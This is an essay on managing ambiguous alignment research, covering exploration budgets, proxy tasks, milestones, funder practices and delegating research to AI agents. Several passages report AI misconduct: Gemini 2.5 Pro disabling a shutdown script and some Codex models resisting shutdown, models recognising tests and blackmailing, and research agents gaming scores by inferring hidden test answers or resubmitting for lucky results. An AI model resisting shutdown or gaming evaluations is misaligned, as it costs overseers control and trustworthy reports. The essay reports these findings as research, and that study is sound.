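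The group also needs enough people to follow up what the explorers find. If each new question takes two people six months, or one person-year, five questions a year would occupy five of the eight other researchers and leave three for existing commitments. With six explorers, the group would find about eight questions a year but have only six people to pursue them, so it couldn't follow up every question.

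Luck strongly affects numbers this small. With 52 explorations and a true yield of one in ten, the group has about a 10% chance of finding two questions or fewer in a year. A single pair has about a 6% chance of finding none, even if it works well. A manager who ends a pair's contract after one bad year will sometimes punish researchers for bad luck, and others will notice that milestones are safer for their careers.

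Nobody has measured the yield for alignment research, so a group would have to estimate it from its own records. The explorers may be worthwhile even at a much lower rate. Four explorers use 48 person-months a year, and a six-person project that runs for twelve months on the wrong framing wastes 72. If the explorers catch one such mistake a year within the project's first four months, they save at least as much time as they use.

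## Running exploratory projects and setting milestones

The four explorers in that budget need some kind of plan, but they can't write an ordinary project plan because nobody knows yet what their tasks and results will be. Schrader and colleagues propose that a manager should control the content of the work when a problem is uncertain, but only the process when it is ambiguous.

### Control of content and control of process

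A manager controls content by describing each task before work begins, including what it needs and what it should produce. If the tasks depend on each other, the manager can put them in order with a *design structure matrix*, a grid with a row and a column for each task and a mark wherever the row's task needs a result from the column's task. If some order puts all the marks below the diagonal, nobody has to wait for a later task. Marks that stay above the diagonal show which tasks people will have to repeat.

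Schrader and colleagues add that this works even when the results are very hard to predict, as long as people know what information they need and how to use it. So unpredictable results are a poor reason not to set a schedule. In March, a team may have no idea whether a model will cheat on 2% or 40% of its tasks, but still be able to say when it will find out.

When the problem is ambiguous, task and role descriptions can only name parts of the search. For example, one person generates ideas, another champions them, and a gatekeeper brings in outside knowledge. The table shows how both kinds of control apply to a group that studies why models behave differently in tests.

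| Part of the plan | Content control: measure how much more a model cheats on ordinary work than on tests | Process control: find out which differences between tests and ordinary work matter |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Write 1,000 pairs of tasks, run the model on them and label the results | Collect puzzling cases, ask several people to explain them and try small experiments |
| Roles | A task writer, an engineer and two labellers | Someone who proposes explanations, someone who looks for relevant work in other fields and someone who argues against the current favourite |
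| Fixed in advance | The measure, the number of pairs and the delivery date | The length of the search, its budget, the dates of check-ins and who decides what happens next |
| Signs of progress | Pairs finished, and how often the labellers agree | Explanations added or ruled out, and predictions tested |
| End product | An estimate with a margin of error | A question the group can plan for, or a decision to stop |

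A manager who controls only the process can still measure whether the final result serves its purpose. Schrader and colleagues suggest judging a new product by its success in the market. An alignment group has no market, so it needs another test of its final result.

They also expect an organisation suited to one kind of work to be inefficient at the other. A group that does both should therefore not use one reporting form for everybody, because people doing exploratory work will invent deliverables if they are required to list them.

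### How managers lead an open conversation

In the talk that Dumez wrote up, Lester compared the manager of an interpretive process to the hostess of a cocktail party. She invites people who differ, because guests who are too alike get bored. She forms small groups and gives each something to talk about. When a conversation flags, she breaks up the group, suggests a new idea or brings in another guest. An analytic manager instead sets objectives, and calls meetings to settle conflicts and get rid of ambiguity. In their book, Lester and Piore write that the manager's main duty is "to remove the organizational barriers" that would prevent such conversations (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2006).

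In the cellular telephone case, radio engineers and telephone engineers worked together, and they did not settle for a long time whether they were designing a radio or a telephone. The boundaries between the parts also kept moving. As the device shrank from a car phone to a portable one, functions had to move from the handset into the network, which according to Piore upset the division of labour that several companies had planned. If a manager had given each team a fixed component at the start, this change would have been harder.

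Lester wanted the participants to develop a common language but keep their different perspectives. If they came to see everything the same way, he thought the conversation had gone too far and needed new people. An alignment group trying to work out what deception is might invite someone who trains models, an interpretability researcher, a fraud investigator and a developmental psychologist. It could ask each of them to sort the same 30 transcripts without first settling whether deception requires intent.

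Lester and Piore are less helpful on when to stop. All the firms they studied moved from an open phase to analysis, though at different speeds and to different degrees. Piore reports that each of the major cellular companies reorganised when it began to lose its market and needed large investments to stay in the industry. AT&T moved its cellular unit out of Bell Labs, made it responsible for its own profits, and staffed it mostly from other divisions, with few of the Bell Labs managers moving along with it. So the companies closed the discussion because they were short of money or customers, not because anyone had judged the question settled. Nokia and Motorola at least tried to keep some memory of the open phase. A research group can do this with little effort by recording which framings it rejected and why, and by moving at least one of the explorers to the next project.

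Borrus complained in Issues in Science and Technology that the book makes no real attempt to turn its insights into practical advice. Michel Villette, who was in the audience at Lester's talk, thought that managers lacked freedom more than vocabulary, because their companies made them think in terms of standard project management. If he is right, teaching a team leader to run an open discussion won't help while the funder still asks for a list of deliverables. In an essay for business readers, Lester and Piore write that the great corporate laboratories supported open-ended conversation, but that companies have since closed them or turned them towards shorter-term goals.

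The hostess has to protect the conversation rather than the interests of one guest. Paul Duguid asked who would be independent enough to do this when Microsoft and Intel discuss what to build into a chip. An AI company that invites outsiders to discuss what "aligned" should mean has the same difficulty, because it has an interest in definitions that make its products look good. A university may be a better host. Martinez Vela (2007), in *The Duality of Innovation*, compared the machinery industry of Tampere, Finland, with the NASCAR racing teams around Charlotte, North Carolina. In Tampere, where innovation was mainly interpretive, the local university provided places for conversation and people to talk to. The racing teams innovated analytically, and the local university played essentially no part.

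Duguid also thought that a breakdown in conversation could be valuable, because polite talk may hide a disagreement that only a breakdown reveals. A host can cause a small breakdown by asking everyone to predict the result of the same experiment. People who seemed to agree about what deception is may predict opposite results.

### Google DeepMind's rules for exploring

Alignment researchers have written rules of their own. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which by then regretted how it had spent 2024 on sparse autoencoders, published the procedure it now recommends. It separates *focused* projects from *exploratory* ones. A focused project starts with an account of how the work could make advanced AI safer. The team picks an intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star, and then a *proxy task*, something it can test on today's models to track progress towards that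 goal. In an exploratory project, curiosity guides the work and the proxy task comes last:

1. Choose a promising setting, one that resembles future systems in important ways and where interesting behaviour is likely to turn up. The team suggests models that reason at length and real cases of deception, preferably ones that few people have studied. It advises against tiny models and models that researchers have trained to misbehave, because their quirks may not appear elsewhere.
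2. Set a time box of about two weeks, or longer where experiments are slow. During this time people may follow their curiosity without thinking about proxy tasks.
3. Stop at least once every few days to ask what the main idea is and which threads look most promising.
4. At the end, look for a proxy task that could show whether the insight is real, ideally with the help of someone from outside the project.
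5. If there is no such task, drop the project or try another approach. A team that wants to go on anyway may have one extension, also of fixed length.

The proxy task can be as simple as predicting that a certain change to the model will have a certain effect, but the effect should mean something to people who don't use the same tools. Suppose a team finds a sparse autoencoder feature that seems to stand for "this is a test". Showing that the feature responds to the right words is weak evidence. The team would do better to show that the model blackmails people more often when they suppress the feature.

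One of the team's examples, which it says it has simplified, is a project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin. To find out what a model learns when developers train it to reason, they compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but had not learned when to do it. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only determined when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The idea for the hybrid came from the exploration, so the researchers could not have planned it at the start.

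A successful prediction about one model does not show that the same explanation holds for others. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. If so, a clearer instruction should help, and when the team told the model that shutdown took absolute precedence, it complied every time. But when the research group Palisade tried this instruction on other companies' models, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted, so it would have been a mistake to treat confusion as the explanation for resistance to shutdown in general.

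The team often recommends that less experienced researchers mix the two kinds of project by choosing a tentative proxy task, working on it for a few days, and then deciding whether to keep it. The team did this with records of Gemini 3 Pro's training, which were clearly interesting but had no obvious use. It looked for strange behaviour and found signs of something like frustration, including the sentence "My trust in reality is fading." It also looked for and found signs that the model knew it was being tested. The work became much more productive once the team had even a provisional goal.

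These rules come from one team's experience with its own projects and those of researchers it supervised, and nobody has compared two-week explorations with longer ones. The rules are also not entirely strict. In reply to the objection that breakthroughs take longer, the essay describes the two weeks as a check-in, after which people can continue if they have ideas or see progress. A manager can reconcile this with the limit of one extension by applying the limit only to teams that still have nothing to test. A pair given a two-week extension would then lose at most eight person-weeks.

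### Two months without a sharp goal

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which then had five members, took a month or two to find a definite question in its project on "What is the Assistant?". These rules allow a two-week exploration and a two-week extension, so they would have ended the project after four weeks, quite possibly just before the team found its question.

According to Google DeepMind's essay, Lindsey's team starts with an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries whatever might explain it. Members look at the model's features, train probes, steer its activity, or write the beginning of its answer and see how it continues. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing too much on them.

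In the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, the team needed to explore for longer to understand what its interventions were doing. If it had taken "the model no longer mentions tests" as its proxy task, it could have declared success with any of several steering directions that led to no blackmail, and learned little. Aiming for more blackmail wouldn't have worked either. The team wanted to measure how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and researchers who search for the intervention that causes the most blackmail will find one whether or not the model is dangerous.

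Google DeepMind's team thinks Lindsey's team had two advantages that justified relaxing the rules. Lindsey's team was among the first to look inside new frontier models and had data that outsiders lack, so it had a good chance of finding something wherever it looked. It also had excellent judgement about which threads to follow. The DeepMind team doesn't expect many readers of its essay to have either advantage.

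This seems right, but the second advantage is hard to recognise in advance, and most researchers think they have good judgement. A manager can look at the researcher's record instead. If two of someone's last four explorations ended in a successful test, a two-month project is reasonable. Someone without such a record should start with two weeks, especially on a public model that hundreds of other people have already examined. The manager should also allow for failures the group hasn't heard about. The Assistant project is known because it worked, and a team that spent two months on a vague question and found nothing would have had little to publish.

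### Do proxy tasks crowd out understanding?

Some researchers object to asking for a proxy task even at the end of a project. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, replied to Google DeepMind's essay with the example of Galileo's telescope. By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were grinding lenses for spectacles, which Bau regards as pragmatic science at its best. In 1609, Galileo used their glass to improve the magnification of the new Dutch spyglass from three-fold to twenty-fold. He showed the senators of Venice ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter. If the senate had judged his work only by how early he could spot a ship, it would have given him no credit for these observations.

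A reader replied that Galileo had already been thinking about the great scientific disputes of his time and hoped the telescope would provide evidence about them. Bau agreed and revised a paragraph to say more about Galileo's interest in Copernicus's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. The corrected story supports choosing a promising setting more than it supports having no direction. It is still a reason not to demand a useful application within two weeks.

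*The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes how the crowding out might happen. Reviewers compare interpretability with simple methods that ignore a model's internals and take far fewer resources. The work that survives is then whatever beat the simple methods, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding. People may intend to judge research by both understanding and performance, but in practice "the metric one eats the other". As an example, the essay criticises tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. Nobody can trace which part of the activity led to the description, and the description may include thoughts the model never had.

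Google DeepMind's team responds to this kind of worry by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers, who did not know the goal, to discover it. The team admits in a footnote that the researchers also had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a clever search for those documents. The critics could fairly say that even this task, which seems to require understanding the model, rewarded something else.

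*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the shift to proxy tasks but warns that, by Goodhart's law, the more a team optimises a proxy task, the more likely the task is to drift away from the real goal. Google DeepMind's essay gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it should lie. The detector will do very well on a test made of such cases but will miss a model that deceives people strategically.

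Commenters on the essay disagreed about which tasks are the best proxies. One said that writing the start of a model's answer is a good way to extract its secrets today, but that a smarter model may recognize the trick. Researchers could train a current model to recognize it and see whether the method still works, which might reveal more about future systems than testing an ordinary model. A member of the team liked artificial models for testing one specific prediction, but not for open exploration, where researchers might discover only what the training had put there. The two eventually largely agreed. Managers may therefore need one model for exploration and another for testing what it finds.

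Another commenter would let a team continue without a proxy task if the team could explain why one was hard to find and why the work was worth pursuing anyway. The commenter acknowledged that this was a much higher bar. The exception is sensible because without it a group would study only what it can test now, which is much of what Bau and Richard Ngo object to. None of the critics has measured how much research has been lost to proxy tasks, and Google DeepMind's team has not measured how much time researchers waste by following their curiosity.

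### Milestones that can expose a wrong framing

Managers usually use milestones to check whether a team is on schedule. A milestone can also show whether the team is working on the right problem, but only if a team working on the wrong problem would probably miss it.

Google DeepMind's team judges a proxy task by asking whether succeeding at it would really make you believe you had made progress towards the goal. Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that its training method makes a model more honest in general, and it is considering two tests. A method that works would pass either test 90% of the time. A method that doesn't work would pass the easy test 80% of the time and the demanding test 20%. The team can then use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that its method works after each result.

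| Test | Belief before | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 33% | 18% |
| Demanding | 30% | 66% | 5% |

Passing the easy test should hardly change anyone's mind, even if it looks good in a progress report. The team can roughly estimate the 80% and the 20% by asking someone to invent ways to pass the test without making the model more honest. If that person thinks of five in an hour, the test is too easy.

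Suppose a team wants models to behave the same way in tests and in ordinary use. A model that recognised both kinds of task as tests would meet the milestone "Reduce the difference in cheating to less than one percentage point by June". A better milestone is a prediction. By June, the team writes down how often it expects the model to cheat on 200 new tasks written by somebody outside the team. If the prediction is wrong by more than five percentage points, the team reviews its list of causes. If the predicted rate is 10% and is correct, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or about two points, so chance alone would trigger a review only about 2% of the time.

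A good milestone also leaves the method open. Google DeepMind describes a focused project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang on misleading cues in training data. Every example in their data contained the cue, and the task was to stop a model from learning it without changing the data. They kept this task even as they switched datasets and tried several methods that failed. The method that worked switched off the parts of the model's activity that corresponded to the unwanted concept. If the milestone had named their first method, they could have met it without solving the problem.

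The team should also set a date to review its framing of the problem, separately from its progress reviews. In a twelve-month project, this could be after three months, when three quarters of the budget is left. Before the project starts, the team writes down which results would count against its framing. At the review, it compares these with what happened, lists the assumptions it still hasn't tested, and asks what it would work on if it were starting now. The team should keep the review date even if milestones slip, because a team that keeps missing milestones needs the review most.

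Teams will sometimes have to change the proxy task. Google DeepMind's essay recommends this whenever the task stops tracking the goal, but a failing team can also use such a change as an excuse. As a safeguard, the team can record the old task, the new one and the reason for the change, and report results on both tasks.

An *outside reader* makes it harder for the team to fool itself. This person should see the question, the proxy task and the raw results before hearing the team's explanation, and then try to explain the results in another way. Half a day is probably enough for a small project. The reader should have nothing to gain from the project's success, and the team should want criticism. Staff at ARPA-E, which funds risky energy research for the US Department of Energy, seem to have welcomed it. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) describes a habit of "constructive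 confrontation", borrowed from the chip maker Intel, in which people attack an idea to improve it, without fear of reprisals. Several former programme directors thought the worst response to a new proposal was for no one to challenge it.

### How ARPA-E revises and stops projects

ARPA-E is also a good example of a funder that uses milestones but will change the original plan. It reviews each project's milestones and work plan every quarter, according to ExecutiveGov. Its staff can change the milestones, budget or schedule. They can also quickly end a project that isn't progressing, as Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone* explains, whereas most public funders largely leave projects alone after approving them.

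Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used the agency's internal data to study these decisions. Staff changed projects frequently, most often their schedules. They responded more strongly to poor performance than to good, and so were quicker to rescue or cut a struggling project than to expand a successful one. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term results, such as publications or patents, than projects of the same final size that had not been cut. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make this kind of public research more productive if the funder is willing to take large risks at the start.

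Cut projects did worse than other projects with similar final budgets, which suggests that staff were cutting the right ones. But the cut itself may have done some of the damage, since a team that planned for three years and gets two has spent part of its time preparing for work it will never do. The study is observational, and ARPA-E did not choose at random which projects to cut, so it is hard to separate the two explanations.

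Stopping some projects early lets a funder start more, but this produces more successes only if the funder is good enough at choosing which to stop. Suppose it can pay for 60 years of project time. If every project runs for three years, it can fund 20. If it stops half of them after one year, the average length is two years and it can fund 30. It then gets more successes only if it keeps more than two thirds of the projects that would have succeeded, since 30 × 2/3 is 20. A funder that stopped half of its projects at random would finish 15 and should expect fewer successes than one that finished all 20.

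ARPA-E's staff can meet that condition when the test is whether a battery holds its charge. For an ambiguous alignment project, an early score may be a poor predictor of eventual success, and the bias towards reacting to poor performance could be harmful. A project with the wrong framing would get through every quarterly review if its score kept rising, while a team that had just discovered that its question was confused would appear to be failing. The funder should therefore ask at each review whether the team is slow or has learned that its question is wrong. A slow team may need a later deadline, but a team with the wrong question needs a new project and deserves some credit for discovering the problem.

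Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the agency's model suits research that serves a mission and develops technologies at an early stage, before they start improving rapidly. Alignment has a mission, but its researchers do not agree on what would count as improvement. Outside assessments of ARPA-E mostly rely on measures that alignment lacks. Grist reports that the agency's $4 billion of investment led to more than $20 billion in further funding and over 1,400 patents. Projects it funded were much more likely to get further funding and patents than projects it rejected, but we would expect this if the agency was even fairly good at choosing projects.

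Most ARPA-E programmes begin with a director who decides which problem to solve and why. Every three years, however, the agency also invites proposals on anything within its mission, and an official told ExecutiveGov that this had turned up areas "that we had no idea existed". An alignment funder that publishes a list of priorities could easily hold a similar open round, so that outsiders can point out what is missing from the list.

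### Refine, a programme for finding new framings

The Refine incubator aimed mainly to produce new framings of the alignment problem. Adam Shimi ran it in 2022 at Conjecture, an alignment company in London. He thought existing programmes trained people to join established lines of research, and none helped them start their own. Refine paid a small group of aspiring researchers for three months to find and develop new "bets", meaning ideas about alignment that were promising enough to try for a few more months.

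Shimi controlled only the process. He could choose the people, the length of the programme and how much feedback they got, but he could not say what ideas they should have. After the first group finished, he published the lessons he had drawn and announced that he was not planning another.

That decision is a judgement on whether the programme was worth repeating in that form, and it doesn't show that a search for new framings is bound to fail. The programme had only one small group and no comparison group. Three months is very short to learn a field, find a fault in how its researchers see their problem and develop an alternative. If one participant in ten could do this, a group of five would produce no new framing 59% of the time (0.9⁵), even if the programme worked as intended.

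Anyone who tries this again should decide beforehand how to recognise a new framing. They could ask each participant which experiment or proof somebody would attempt under the new framing that nobody would have attempted under the old ones. This is a more useful test than novelty, because it is easy to describe an old problem in unfamiliar words. An outside reader could judge the answers a year later, when it is clearer whether anyone made the attempt.

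### Warning signs

Managers often notice that a project is in trouble before a review is due. Each of the signs below can have an innocent explanation, so the response is usually a quick check.

| Warning sign | What may be wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A team asks for a second extension | The exploration has no way to end, or the experiments are slower than anyone allowed for | Stop, unless someone outside the project can explain what the team has found so far and what it would test next |
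| The score rises while predictions about new cases fail | The proxy task no longer tracks the goal | Pause work on the score, get new cases from an outsider and replace the task if the failures continue |
| No other team builds on the results | The results matter only within this team's framing, or others can't reproduce or find them | Ask two likely users what they would need, and pay one of them to repeat the main experiment |
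| The dates keep moving but the question never changes | The team is treating a wrong question as slow progress | Hold the review of the framing before agreeing to another date |
| The question changes every month and nobody tests anything | The group is wandering | Set a tentative proxy task for a few days, or move the people to a focused project for a while |
| The team can explain every result, including opposite ones | No evidence could count against its framing | Have the team write down, before the next experiment, which result would prove it wrong |
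| Everyone in an open discussion agrees | People have stopped contributing different views, or are too polite to | Ask each person privately to predict the same experiment, and invite someone from another field |
| A simple method does as well as the team's special one | The team chose the problem to suit its tools | Use the simple method, and ask what the special one can do that nothing else can |

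## Giving research tasks to AI agents when the question is unclear

*AI agents* are language models that can write code, run it and act on the results for hours. They can now do much of the work in a milestone plan that used to need a person, such as writing a thousand pairs of tasks, running a model on them and labelling the results. Agents are easiest to use when somebody can say in advance what a good result looks like and then check for it. People can seldom do that when choosing a question, so this choice may take up more of their time.

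Suppose a project takes a researcher ten weeks, two for choosing and revising the question and eight for everything else. If agents cut the eight weeks to two, mostly spent checking their work, the question takes up half of the researcher's time instead of a fifth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own researchers, similarly predicts that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take a growing share of effort and become the bottlenecks.

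When agents speed up a project, a wrong question also wastes less time. For the team of six with a twelve-month project, a month's search that always reveals a bad framing was worthwhile if the framing had more than an 8% chance of being bad. If agents shorten the project to three months, the threshold rises to 6/18, or 33%. So automation is often a reason to try a framing rather than keep debating it. This only works if the trial would reveal a bad framing, because otherwise the team gets results about the wrong question faster.

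Testing and checking could also take up the time that agents save. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check what AI produces. For them, this work had become the bottleneck. An alignment group whose experiments run on computers can clear a backlog of hypotheses more easily than a chemistry laboratory can, but it still has to check the AI's output.

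### What research agents do now

In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents completed researchers' tasks unaided, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

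OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could raise the overall success rate without any improvement in the agents. For example, researchers might give agents only monitoring and serving tasks, with success rates that stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving. If the share of monitoring tasks then rose from 20% to 50%, overall success would rise from 36% to 52%.

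According to the September report, very little of the text that agents produce at OpenAI is planning. A plan can be one sentence long, so this share doesn't measure how much agents influence the choice of research. Interviews are more informative. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement. They said that the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

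### Alignment experiments with a set score

Two experiments in 2026 gave agents alignment problems with a score to improve. The first concerned a problem that people may face with very capable systems: how to train a model when its supervisor is less capable than the model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small model as the supervisor. It labelled training examples, with many mistakes, and a larger model had to learn from these labels. The score was the *performance gap recovered*,

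(*m* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*)

where *w* is the small model's accuracy, *s* is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and *m* is its accuracy with the method under test. If *w* is 60% and *s* is 80%, a method that reaches 64.6% scores 0.23 and one that reaches 79.4% scores 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on data about which chatbot answers people prefer, and scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which could read each other's findings, scored 0.97 on the same data within five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they could invent methods, while the people tuned known ones. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever scored well by luck.

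The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another good method failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, performance improved by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied the method badly.

The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so they could ignore the supervisor. On the coding data, they ran the programs to see which worked. They also retrained with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result, and they worked out some hidden test answers from changes in their score. Wen and colleagues closed some of these loopholes, but the agents found others. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving from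 having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner designed their evaluation more defensively in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, and had teams of five agents look for training methods that reduced one failure at a time in a small model. Each failure had three to five tests. For each test, they measured what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score was closed by the method. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on the third scored zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks, and kept one test secret from the agents.

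The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for *reward hacking*, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The top method beat the untrained model on all ten secret tests. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 alignment researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. On the seven failures these ideas covered, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

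Cheating was found in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Each agent also had to write a short paper on its method before training, much like a preregistration, and could not change the paper once the results were in.

In both experiments, people had already decided what the problem was. Chen and colleagues defined sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth, so a model that praised every bad poem could still do well. They acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. Another version of the paper has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

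### Checking by experiment and checking by argument

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people judge the results. Some research has a score that should go up. Ordinary experimental science may have no single score, but new data keep correcting people's interpretations. In conceptual research, people mostly have to rely on arguments, as they do in philosophy. Working out whether a safety method would still work on a system that can deceive its testers is an example of conceptual research.

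Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating the empirical part of alignment research, because people can judge it about as well as they judge research on making models more capable. He worries more about conceptual work, because if people can't reliably tell a good argument from a bad one, they can't train a model to produce good ones or notice when it fails to. He would automate empirical work first and use the extra labour to make conceptual work easier to trust. For example, agents could study how training carries over to new situations, or help people find the weak step in an argument. People could judge how a model arrived at its answer as well as the answer.

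The two kinds of work are hard to separate in practice. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even an experiment with a clear result involves judgements about which behaviours to look for and what the result implies about a more capable system. They call a task *fuzzy* if it has no clear criteria for success, and are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One of their examples is deciding which research directions deserve more resources, which is much of a research head's job.

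When a research question is unclear, AI agents' mistakes will probably be harder to find than people's. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents also produce more work than people can review carefully, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

Shared mistakes can make a large body of evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model secretly pursues its own goals, then reads ten papers that each report a result twice as likely if the model does not. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to 1/(1 + 2¹⁰), or about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and the reader still thinks there is a 20% chance that the assumption is wrong and the papers are worthless. The chance is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 10%.

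Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often agents make such mistakes in alignment research, or whether people make fewer. Human researchers also share assumptions, as interpretability researchers did about sparse autoencoders. Their argument is a good reason to check where results came from before counting them as independent evidence.

### Whether agents can help to choose the question

No 2026 experiment seems to have tested how well models do conceptual alignment research. The closest large study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), covers other sciences. It invited scientists who had written 121,640 recent preprints to judge ideas that language models had generated from their papers, and 6,749 replied. Models that reason before answering explored a wider range of hypotheses than models that don't, but none suggested unprompted that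 an effect might not exist. The models did worst in fields where several theories compete and interpretation depends on context, and alignment seems to be much like those fields.

Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, so a group can't simply rely on one model to pick the best framing proposed by another. But the scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, so they might have given a low rating to an idea that showed their question was confused. The study may therefore underestimate how well models come up with such ideas.

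Scientists already use AI when their research question is unclear. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it what to investigate when they were exploring directions. When developing a specific question, they usually supplied the question or idea and asked ChatGPT to help refine or evaluate it. These habits show what scientists find convenient, which may differ from what the model does well.

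There are also serious reasons to think agents will soon be good at framing research questions. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A model that can invent a mathematical object nobody had thought of might also invent a better concept of deception. One OpenAI researcher told the company they had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

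But people had posed the conjecture, and a computer could check the proof. Checking mattered even in mathematics, where OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI. An equally basic mistake in an argument about what "aligned" should mean could go unnoticed for years. The mathematical results are therefore good evidence that models can have new ideas, but much weaker evidence that anyone could tell which of the models' new framings to adopt.

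The alignment experiments suggest that people's advantage over AI agents in choosing a research direction may already be shrinking when the work is scored. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents did better when each started from a different, loosely described direction. Without one, they soon converged on a few approaches. Chen and colleagues, using the newer Claude Opus 4.8, found that starting from a human researcher's idea made no difference, even when five agents received five different ideas. Their agents had also read a literature survey, which may have served the same purpose.

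### Deciding what to delegate

A group can write down how it frames the problem before any agent begins work. If it wants to reduce sycophancy, for example, it could define the problem as the model backing down when a user disputes a fact, or more broadly as the model trying to please, with backing down on facts as only one result. The group should record which behaviours count, what it thinks causes them, and what it is leaving out. A colleague might guess what was left out, but an agent trying to improve a score has little reason to.

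The group then asks what result would show the framing to be wrong. For the first framing, this could be a model that stops giving way on facts but praises weak essays as often as before. Some agents can look for such cases while others improve the score. The agents improving the score should not see the cases, because they may train the model on similar ones, and the cases would then no longer test the framing.

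Agents make it affordable to try rival framings of a question at once. Three framings, each with five agents working for 48 hours, take 720 agent-hours. At the $22 per agent-hour that Wen and colleagues paid, including computing, this costs about $16,000. The same money would buy about 106 hours of a researcher's time at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. At least one framing should come from a person outside the group, because copies of one model may all overlook the same thing.

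The group can then test each model on the other framing's cases as well as its own. The figures here are invented.

| Training | Gives way on facts | Praises weak essays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% |
| Under the first framing | 10% | 58% |
| Under the second framing | 15% | 20% |

This pattern would favour the second framing, because training against a wish to please also fixed most of the problem with facts. If each kind of training improved only its own column, the group might have two separate problems. When parallel attempts share one goal, the group can pick the winner using an agreed score, but these framings differ in what should be scored. Somebody has to decide whether giving way on facts by five more points matters more than the praise.

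One named person should be responsible for changing the question. Agents may propose a change and collect evidence for it, but they should keep working on the original question until that person approves the change. Otherwise, an agent that makes no progress on a hard question could drift to an easier one, and the group would mistake the result for an answer to the original question.

That person needs enough time to look at the work. Reading 150 write-ups for 20 minutes each takes 50 hours, so they will have to read a sample. A sample is a poor way to catch cheating. If 2.4% of attempts involve cheating, 20 random write-ups will include a case only about 38% of the time, so even a reader who would recognise it will often not see any. Automated monitoring is better for that, and the person can read for results that do not fit the framing.

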